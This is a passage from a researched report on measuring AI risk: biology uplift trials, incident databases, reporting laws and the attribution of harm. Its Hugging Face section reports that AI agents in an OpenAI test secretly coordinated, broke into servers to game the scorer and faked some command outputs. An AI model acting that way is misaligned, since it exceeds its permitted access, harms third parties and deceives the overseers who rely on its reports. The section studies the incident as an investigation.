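Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent, compared with 16 percent of the whole AI group. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 percent as an upper limit on the success rate for the hands-on work, because people who chose the wrong DNA might also have made mistakes in the laboratory. The 29 were also probably more careful or more able than average. If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task. That gives a rough upper limit of 32 percent for the AI group, compared with 18 percent for the control group.

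These numbers cover only the AI group. The control group presumably made design mistakes too, and without a matching count it is hard to say how much of the missing uplift was due to bad advice. The reanalysis does weaken the popular explanation that novices failed because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain only through experience. More than half of those who requested materials never reached the point where practical skill alone could decide the outcome.

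Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems likely for molecular cloning, but nobody can infer the size of the increase from the quality of the advice, because participants would still have to do the hands-on work.

Forecasters expect slower change. Parry and colleagues, of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked a panel of superforecasters and experts to predict the results of repeating the trial with newer models. After seeing the 2025 result, the panel gave a median forecast that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. If the panel is right and the control group stays at 6.6 percent, a repeat of the same size in 2030 would have only about a 25 percent chance of detecting the difference between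 the groups. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 510 people per group. But Parry and colleagues note that AI models have been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, so the panel may be too cautious.

Some trial findings go out of date faster than others. If a trial shows that a model gives substantial help, later models will probably give at least as much, unless developers add safeguards. If a trial shows little help, that may stop being true with the next release. The control group's success rate should stay valid longer than either finding, since it does not depend on any model. It gives designers of the next trial a much better figure than the 18.8 percent that Hong and colleagues had to assume. Researchers can also put participants' questions from the saved conversations to a new model and check whether its answers are now correct. This is much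 cheaper than a new trial, but it measures only the advice, not what a novice would do with it.

### Cost and release schedules

The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of a team of four for more than a year. Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run it, thinks money is a smaller obstacle than people assume. In his view, the scarce resource is people who can organise such a trial, from ethics approval and recruitment to the daily running of a laboratory. He estimates that two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models now beat most benchmarks within months.

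The power calculation makes cost a bigger concern. At the Cambridge trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with two groups of 250 people would cost around $6.2 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure should be lower. He adds that giving participants already recruited another AI model to use is straightforward.

The timing of trials is harder to fix. Righetti writes that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while his trial was running. A company that ran a full laboratory trial of each model would either delay every release by months or release the model before getting the results.

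Righetti therefore proposes that companies keep running benchmarks on each new model, while a separate programme of trials, perhaps two a year, checks whether the benchmark scores still reflect what people can do. One trial could cover several models. Companies could jointly fund the programme, or government AI safety institutes could run it. If officials needed constant evidence for a time, researchers could keep recruiting participants as new models appeared.

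Suppose trials begin each January and July and last eight weeks. A model released in February would first enter a trial in July, and results could not arrive before September, seven months after release. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can then add filters or restrict access. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in such a case if misuse is unlikely.

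This reasoning fails for irreversible releases. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that decisions to release a model this way are often irreversible. After a worrying result in September, a developer could not recall the copies already downloaded or add filters to them. Righetti accepts this limit to his proposal. He also would not rely on the proposal if the danger between trials were intolerable or the wait for the next trial too long.

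Regulators need evidence before an irreversible release, and a trial of an earlier model could supply some of it. The best downloadable models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so a trial that found large uplift from a closed model would give regulators warning about the downloadable models likely to follow. A finding of little uplift would be less useful, because people who download a model can train it further on biological data and make it more helpful than the version in the trial.

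Righetti also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If developers start only after an alarming result, the safeguards will be late or rushed. Using the filters early also gives developers time to adjust them so that they block fewer legitimate scientific questions.

### Comparing two models on one task

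A shorter experiment would cost less and produce results sooner. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) described a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

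Nobody in the pilot worked without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier METR project that partly explains this design. METR had found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20 percent slower in early 2025, and it began a larger study that August. This time more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, a trial will understate its benefit. Becker and colleagues concluded that their new data were unreliable for this reason, among others. Uplift trials with biologists may have the same problem as AI becomes a normal part of scientific work.

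The fixed-task design needs eight hours per person at a computer, while the Cambridge trial offered each participant 156 hours in a laboratory. The fixed-task design should therefore be much cheaper, and quick enough to run between the end of a model's training and its release. It may also need fewer participants, because everyone attempts the same problem and differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. Researchers also learn more about each person from gradual improvements in a script's speed than from a pass or a fail.

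But, like Reflection's comparison of two models, the result does not show how much either model adds to a search engine. In principle, researchers could fill this gap by running one expensive trial of model A against the internet, then cheap trials of B against A and C against B. This works only if the tasks and participants are similar throughout, and any error in one comparison carries into the next. A speed-up also does not show how much the success rate would change. Someone who works 1.8 times as fast may finish a task they would otherwise have run out of time for, or may reach a step they cannot do any faster. METR's task was in AI research, so researchers would have to adapt the method before it could measure help with biology.

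### Other people and other threats

Righetti stresses that the Cambridge trial directly tested only one threat model, the untrained novice. Other threats involve people with more training. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific education, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. People with such training may need help with only one or two steps. They also know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a model may help them well before it helps a novice. If so, a regulator who waits for evidence of uplift among novices will be late to learn that models help trained people.

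There is still a reasonable case for studying novices, because far more people lack training in biology than have it. A model that made novices capable could therefore add many more possible attackers than one that helped experts. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would want to attack, which no trial can measure.

Trials with experts are also harder to run. Righetti notes that experts are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and that such research needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ widely, so two small random groups may not be alike. Researchers can partly solve this by comparing each expert's results with and without AI, but they then need two tasks of equal difficulty.

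Even for novices, it is uncertain whether a trial overstates or understates the help that AI would give in real life. Several features of the Cambridge trial could make its estimate too low:

- Participants had only four hours of training in the use of AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment may be the best way to ask for help.
- Some of them barely used the models at all.
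- Other companies may take months to build tools on top of a new model that make it more useful, and the trial ended too soon to include them.
- Specialised biology models, which Hong and colleagues say make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, were not among the tools on offer.

Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Other features of the trial could make the estimate too high. There were no safety filters. Participants also could not ask other people for help by email or on discussion forums, as a real attacker might, so some of the benefit attributed to AI may be available elsewhere.

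The effect of supplying a laboratory is harder to judge. It surely helped more people succeed in each group, but uplift depends on the difference between the groups. If AI is good at helping people find suppliers and equipment, the trial left out some of its benefit. If AI is little help with this and most amateurs would fail at it, better laboratory skills would produce fewer additional successful attacks than the trial suggests. Participants also never had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. For these reasons, Righetti regards a trial as one source of evidence among several, although perhaps the most important.

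### From skill to risk

A regulator wants to know how much likelier an attack or an outbreak becomes, but a trial measures only skill. Parry and colleagues tried to link skill to risk by asking their panel for the probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or deliberate release. The outbreak had to cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

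The trial result surprised most of the panel but changed its view of the risk only modestly. Before the panel members saw the result, their median estimate was 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of the original 77 people answered again, knowing the result, and the median was 0.2 percent. Twenty-six had lowered their estimates, 30 had left them unchanged and nine had raised them. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately started lower, at 0.18 percent, and came down to 0.10 percent.

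Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial had a different result. The median estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded. It rose to 0.7 percent if 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 percent of the control group, and to 1.3 percent if half of the participants succeeded. A fivefold increase in the success rate therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk.

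It makes sense that risk would rise more slowly than skill, because an outbreak might begin with an accident in a professional laboratory or with a state weapons programme, and help for novices would change neither. Suppose that a third of the 0.3 percent came from people whose chance of success rises fivefold, and that the rest stayed the same. The total would be 0.2 + (5 × 0.1), which is 0.7 percent. The panel members may have reasoned differently, but an official could use this method to turn a trial result into a change in risk. The answer depends heavily on the share of the risk that comes from those people, which the trial does not measure.

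An increase of 0.4 percentage points in the annual probability of an outbreak that causes $1 trillion in damage adds $4 billion to the expected loss for the year. If the panel's estimates are roughly right, $1.9 million is a small price for a trial that could reveal such an increase.

There are reasons to doubt these estimates. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The estimates moved closer together in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. But by then the panel members had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, and people can converge on a number without it becoming more accurate. Virologists, who know the laboratory work best, had made the least accurate predictions of the trial, with medians of 30 percent success without AI and 40 percent with it. Superforecasters came closer,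 at 8 and 16 percent, though they also expected AI to help far more than it did. The panel could check those predictions against the trial result, but nobody can check a 0.3 percent estimate of an outbreak in the same way, because the most likely outcome in 2028 is no outbreak, whether the true probability is 0.1 percent or 1 percent.

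## What do AI incident records count, and what do they miss?

Incident records count harm that people say has already happened, so nobody has to estimate how a skill measured in a trial would lead to an attack. Their main weakness is coverage, because an event is recorded only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and reports it. Nobody knows what share of events is recorded. Most of the available records come from news stories, although governments have begun to require reports from companies.

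### Databases built from news

According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), aviation inspired the founders of the AI Incident Database, a public website. They wanted developers to learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether to include it. An incident is any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, so an entry does not establish that harm occurred or that AI caused it.

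*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84 percent of them. Richards and colleagues found in 2025 that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a few people happen to read.

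The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead. A news service groups articles about the same event, and a language model sorts the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and irrelevant stories. At the time of the same count, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, partly because it can count one event more than once and picks up general articles about a problem that describe no particular event. The software groups only articles that appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit filed months after a crash may be counted as a new incident.

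Mengesha and colleagues found these differences when they searched for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed general articles and duplicates. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the year, which a language model estimated to describe between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The estimate was so high because two entries covered problems that affected many users at once. A researcher could therefore report 3, 12, 77 or more than 10,000 incidents for the same problem in the same year.

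For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the two databases with the AIAAIC Repository, removed OECD entries that did not describe harm involving AI, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, fewer than the OECD monitor alone had listed a few months earlier.

Incident databases that rely on news reports can also influence what the news covers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called fraud using deepfakes (AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate real people) "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Such coverage may lead journalists to report more cases, which then enter the databases.

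### Reports required by law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that provide high-risk systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | National authorities |
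| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | State authorities |

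The laws define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that the EU defines a "serious incident" as one that has already led to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's "critical safety incident" is much narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

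- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can require a report before anyone is hurt. CalMatters, a California news outlet, reports that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that could kill more than 50 people and events that cause more than $1 billion in theft or damage. New York has adopted California's definition of an incident. If a chatbot contributed to one user's death, that could be a serious incident in the EU but probably not a critical safety incident in California or New York.

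Few people outside government will see these reports. Allmendinger and colleagues note that EU reports on high-risk systems go to authorities, not the public. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's reports go to different bodies, none of which is required to combine or publish them. New York's law does not require publication either.

California exempts the reports from public records requests, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research service. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Members of the public can also submit reports through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

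From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must present the information in combined, anonymised form and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It goes to the legislature and the governor, and CalMatters notes that the public will not learn from it which models were involved. For now, researchers outside government have to depend largely on the news.

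### Six filters between an event and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that an event must meet to appear in a public database. Each condition excludes some kinds of harm more than others.

1. Detection: someone has to notice the harm. Slow and widely spread harms are the easiest to miss. If a credit-scoring model gives worse terms to residents of certain postcodes, no single applicant can see the pattern. Companies' automatic monitors miss failures too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.
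2. Attribution: someone has to recognise that AI was involved. This removes many cases in which the system works out of sight, such as a biased decision that the applicant takes for an ordinary refusal, or a scam message that a criminal wrote with AI.
3. Recording: evidence of the harm has to exist and survive. This removes harms in unregulated fields, where no institution has to keep files, and harms in private conversations that nobody saves.
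4. Disclosure: someone who has the evidence has to share it. Companies may keep failures quiet to protect their reputations, and governments may keep terrorism cases secret.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. This removes stories in languages that contributors do not read and stories that they never come across. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to find, although some search for cases.
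6. Scope: the event has to meet the database's definition. A near miss qualifies for the AI Incident Database, but the OECD monitor lists it separately as a hazard. Gradual harms with no clear beginning or end are hard to list as incidents anywhere.

Publicly traded US companies must tell investors about risks, but only those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. These omissions may have been legal, but they show that financial disclosure is a poor substitute for incident reports.

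An event must pass all six filters to reach the database, so differences in the chance of passing each one compound. Suppose two harms are equally common, but one has a 90 percent chance of passing each filter and the other has a 60 percent chance. Out of 100 events of each kind, about 53 of the first (0.9 to the sixth power) and 5 of the second would reach the database. A reader of the database would conclude that the first harm was more than ten times as common as the second.

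Events are most likely to be recorded if they are sudden, dramatic and clearly linked to AI, and if the victims speak English and can attract attention. A fatal self-driving car crash in the United States will almost certainly appear in a database, while discrimination against thousands of people in a poor country may never appear. The number of records for each kind of harm is therefore a poor guide to which harm regulators should address first.

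### Late reports

Reports of an event can keep arriving for months, so the latest part of an incident series is always incomplete, and harm may seem to be falling when the reports are only late. Epidemiologists correct for the same delay in counts of disease. They use older months, for which nearly all the reports have arrived, to estimate what share of cases is usually reported within a given time. If an incident database normally has 60 percent of a month's events by this point, and it holds 30 records for that month, the estimate is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50 events.

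Reporting delays matter more for some types of incident than for others. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives an average delay of 170 days for incidents with self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database. For deepfakes since 2021, the median was one day. The self-driving average is high because a few reports arrive very late. The paper's fitted curve for self-driving incidents implies that half of the reports arrive within about 17 days and 59 percent within 30 days, but 12 percent take more than a year.

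Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date the harm started with the date in the database for AI incidents of all kinds where they had both. The median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days. A harm can continue for months before there is anything obvious to report, so some of this time is not a reporting delay in the usual sense.

The correction becomes unreliable when few reports have arrived. If only 10 percent of a month's events are in the database, three records give an estimate of 30 events and four give 40. The correction also assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If journalists lose interest and the share of events recorded by that point falls from 60 to 50 percent, 30 records represent 60 events, but the correction still estimates 50. The method also estimates only the events that will eventually enter the database, not those that the six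 filters permanently exclude.

### Growing use

Researchers also need to adjust incident counts for how much AI is used. If incidents double while use triples, the rate of incidents falls by one third. However, measures of use are hard to find.

Mengesha and colleagues had to piece together an estimate for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They started with the number of weekly ChatGPT users and adjusted it for the share who live in the US and for the use of other chatbots. OpenAI had said that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published test results on how often its models responded badly to such conversations. The researchers applied both figures to every chatbot.

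| US conversations | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User seeks support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

A health service planning for demand would need the total, which rose, while an official who wants to know whether chatbots' safeguards are improving would need the share, which fell.

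The estimates are rough. The 60 percent figure for 2024 is the researchers' reading of OpenAI's results for its older models, and the improvement in 2025 also comes from OpenAI's own tests. Other chatbots may not have improved as much. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the number of bad responses and 1.5 in the number of conversations, the probability that use had risen while the rate fell was only 59 percent. The probability that both had risen was 10 percent, and the remaining cases showed no clear trend.

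*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) was a broader attempt with the same difficulty. It was meant to provide an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Its lead author works for a company that insures AI systems. The paper combines news incidents, lawsuits and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic into an incident index. Its usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, business spending and the amount of text processed. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent.

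The direction of this result is fairly robust, but its size depends on what counts as use. When Trout and colleagues left out one series at a time, the ratio in 2025 ranged from 11 to 31 percent of its 2023 level. Newer models process far more text to answer the same question, which inflates the usage index without creating more opportunities for harm. A narrower comparison within OpenAI showed much less improvement. Moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 between 2024 and 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio fell by only about 12 percent. Better detection may have hidden part of the improvement by increasing the number of violations found.

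Deliberate attacks may have no usable measure of exposure. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and few people report failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

### Events on neither list

Epidemiologists and ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many cases they have missed. It needs two lists of the same kind of event and the number of events that appear on both. Suppose that one database has 200 incidents, another has 300, and 100 appear in both. The larger database found 100 of the 200 incidents in the smaller one, or half. If it also found half of all the incidents that occurred, there must have been 600:

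estimated total = 200 × 300 ÷ 100 = 600

The two databases together contain 400 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed another 200.

The calculation assumes that events on one list are no more likely than other events to be on the second list. AI incident databases probably violate this assumption because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same news sources. Suppose that 1,500 incidents occurred and only 600 reached the news. If one database included a third of those 600 at random and the other included half, they would have 200 and 300 incidents, with about 100 in common. The method would again give 600, the number of incidents in the news, and miss the other 900. If both databases were also more likely to include the most prominent stories, they would have more incidents in common, and the estimate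 would fall below 600.

Matching errors can instead make the estimate too high. If researchers miss 20 of the 100 matches because the two databases describe the same events differently, the estimate rises to 200 × 300 ÷ 80, or 750. A better second list would come from a source that does not depend on journalists, such as hospital records, insurance claims or mandatory reports.

### News reports compared with mandatory reports

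Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a news-based record against a better one. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state within ten days and their mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

The news-based series never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship in which both rise and fall together, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

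The researchers also used each series to classify every month into a phase, such as rapid expansion or a stable level of harm. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. They also found five lasting changes in the level of incidents in the state's data and three in the news-based data. Only two of these occurred at the same time. The paper counts 85 months in the comparison although its dates span only 74, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

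The two sources would disagree somewhat even if reporting were good. The state's figures include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, and the AI Incident Database includes some incidents outside California. The database also had only 75 self-driving incidents in more than ten years, fewer than one a month, so chance alone would keep the correlation low. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against using this news-based series to measure monthly risk, but weaker evidence about databases of more common harms.

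The mileage data made it possible to calculate an incident rate, which neither count of incidents could provide. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the news stayed about the same while companies drove more miles. The rate per million miles seemed to fall, but chance could explain the change (P = 0.27).

News reports were more useful as descriptions of what had happened. From them, the researchers could identify Waymo's arrival on California's roads, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. They argue that a panel of experts could combine such reports with its knowledge of the industry to judge how a risk is developing. This is plausible, but no independent panel has tried it yet, and the researchers who read these reports already knew the industry's history.

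California's law on frontier AI does not require developers to report how much their models are used. The state's incident form must ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies as critical, a short description, and whether it involved a model that the developer was using internally. The state's 2027 summary may therefore give the number of critical incidents, but officials will need data on usage from elsewhere to calculate a rate.

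### Why a reporting duty raises the count

An incomplete record can still show a trend if it misses the same share of events every year. If a database always includes 5 percent of incidents, and its count rises from 50 to 100, the true number has doubled too. Mengesha and colleagues assume a constant share when they compare one year with the next. That assumption no longer holds after a new reporting duty, which is meant to increase the share of events that authorities hear about.

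Suppose that 1,000 harmful events occur each year and 50 of them appear in the news. A new law then requires developers to report incidents and take precautions. The precautions reduce the number of events to 800. If developers report 40 percent of them, the official count is 320, which is more than six times the number previously recorded in the news, even though harmful events fell by a fifth.

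The count would also have jumped if the precautions had failed. With 1,000 events and the same 40 percent reported, there would have been 400 reports. An official who sees 320 reports can't tell whether 800 events occurred and developers reported 40 percent of them, or 1,000 occurred and developers reported 32 percent. To know whether the law reduced harm, the official would need a good estimate of the share reported, which is the hardest quantity to find.

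Comparisons become more useful once reporting has settled, so a regulator could use the second or third year as the baseline. But the share of incidents that gets reported may keep changing as companies learn what they have to report and improve their monitoring. It can also fall, since California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, which could give a company a reason not to look for incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests legal protection for companies that report honestly and credit for those that disclose near misses.

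Attempts to judge a policy from news records have similar problems. The same paper looked for changes in the risk from deepfakes after several new policies. Its estimate of the risk fell after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but not after the EU AI Act or the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety by a group of governments. The researchers conclude that measures work when they apply to platforms and fail when they cannot reach anonymous users. That may be true, but the database contained very few deepfake incidents before 2023, so a handful of records could have made TikTok's policy look successful. The researchers also lacked data on how many people used deepfake software, so they used its popularity on the website GitHub instead.

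A regulator who wants to evaluate a rule needs at least one measure whose recording the rule does not affect. Deaths are useful because hospitals and coroners record them whether or not an AI company files a report. If reports of minor failures rise after a law takes effect while deaths stay level or fall, the rise is more likely to reflect better reporting than more failures. For harms that are very common or very private, such as sexual deepfakes and conversations about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data instead of individual incident reports. A survey can ask similar samples of people the same questions before and after the law takes effect, so a jump in official reports would not by itself change the result.

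## When can a harm be attributed to AI?

A case can enter an incident database even if AI played almost no part in the harm. The system's role matters to a regulator because restricting AI will prevent little harm if the same events would have happened without it.

Reports of AI harm often run three claims together:

- AI was present: someone used an AI system, or one was running, at some point in the events.
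- AI contributed: the system did something that helped to bring about the harm.
- AI was necessary: the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this "but-for" causation.

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to polish an email meant to trick an employee into revealing a password. If the criminal ignores the chatbot's version and sends the original, AI was present but did not contribute to the harm. If the criminal sends the polished version and the employee trusts it because it reads well, AI contributed. Whether AI was necessary depends on how the employee would have reacted to the clumsier original, and nobody observed that reaction.

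A chat log can show that AI was used, but an investigator has to reconstruct the events step by step to show that it contributed to the harm. To show that AI was necessary, the investigator has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and a single incident has no control group. The answer also depends on what the criminal could have used instead. If another company's chatbot was available, the harm may have depended on AI but not on any one company's model.

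Legal definitions of an incident do not fully separate these claims. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* quotes definitions from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, which both cover AI systems that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm. That wording seems to include systems that only contribute to harm. California's SB 53 refers to loss of control "causing" death or injury. Courts usually take "cause" to mean at least that the harm would not have happened otherwise, but the definition does not make this explicit.

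### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

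Investigators rarely get evidence as good as in this case. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

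These records leave no doubt that AI was present and show what it contributed. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of those joined the attack. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the others. The next morning it found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files, and in the afternoon another agent ran code there. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

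METR had an AI model classify the reasoning in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 percent were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. This corrects a July report by The Decoder, a technology news site, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

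Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they thought the scorer would reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for a way to make it accept them. Much of the attack therefore resulted from the agents' mistaken belief in a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

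No human ordered the break-in, so it would not have happened without the agents. To decide what to change, OpenAI or a regulator also needs to know which of the surrounding conditions were necessary: the impossible tasks, the shared package store, the exposed credentials or the safeguards that OpenAI had turned off for the test. A human decision may have mattered too. OpenAI says its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test on 27 June, and that the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it.

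METR found that the impossible tasks contributed by driving agents to search widely for ways to cheat. It did not establish that the attack would have been avoided without them. The agreed scope also excluded several other questions:

- how the behaviour arose in training;
- whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- whether better safeguards would have stopped them, which is also at issue in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

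OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. METR thinks OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

The investigation had other limits. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. Agents had also faked some of the recorded results of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. These problems cast more doubt on the account of the agents' motives than on the sequence of the break-in, which also rests on technical records from both companies.

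### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

There is much less evidence about AI's part in the wave of cyberattacks that followed. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article. It had received fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the September total at 303. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October.

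*Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but gives no number. Xinhua reports the same official figures without mentioning AI. On 12 October, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) said only that attackers were believed to have begun using AI. Four days later, the headline of Sim and Teo's (2026) article, *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed amid surge*, called the attacks "AI-powered", which presents AI's involvement as an established fact.

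The number of reports also differs from the number of attacks. One attack on a cloud provider can expose data from many companies, each of which has to file a report. Companies must report within three to five days of discovering a breach, so some October reports may concern earlier break-ins.

At September's pace, the commission would have received about 162 reports in 16 days. The other 668 reports make up 80 percent of the October total. That percentage is not a reliable estimate of AI's share, because it assumes AI caused the entire increase and none of September's breaches. To make a better estimate, officials would have to group the reports by attack, look for traces of AI tools in each attack, and judge whether the attacker would have got in without those tools.

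The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has better evidence that AI was present. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the NCSC's statement of 24 November, which reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents through an attack. These tools are easy to detect because they make a lot of noise on a network.

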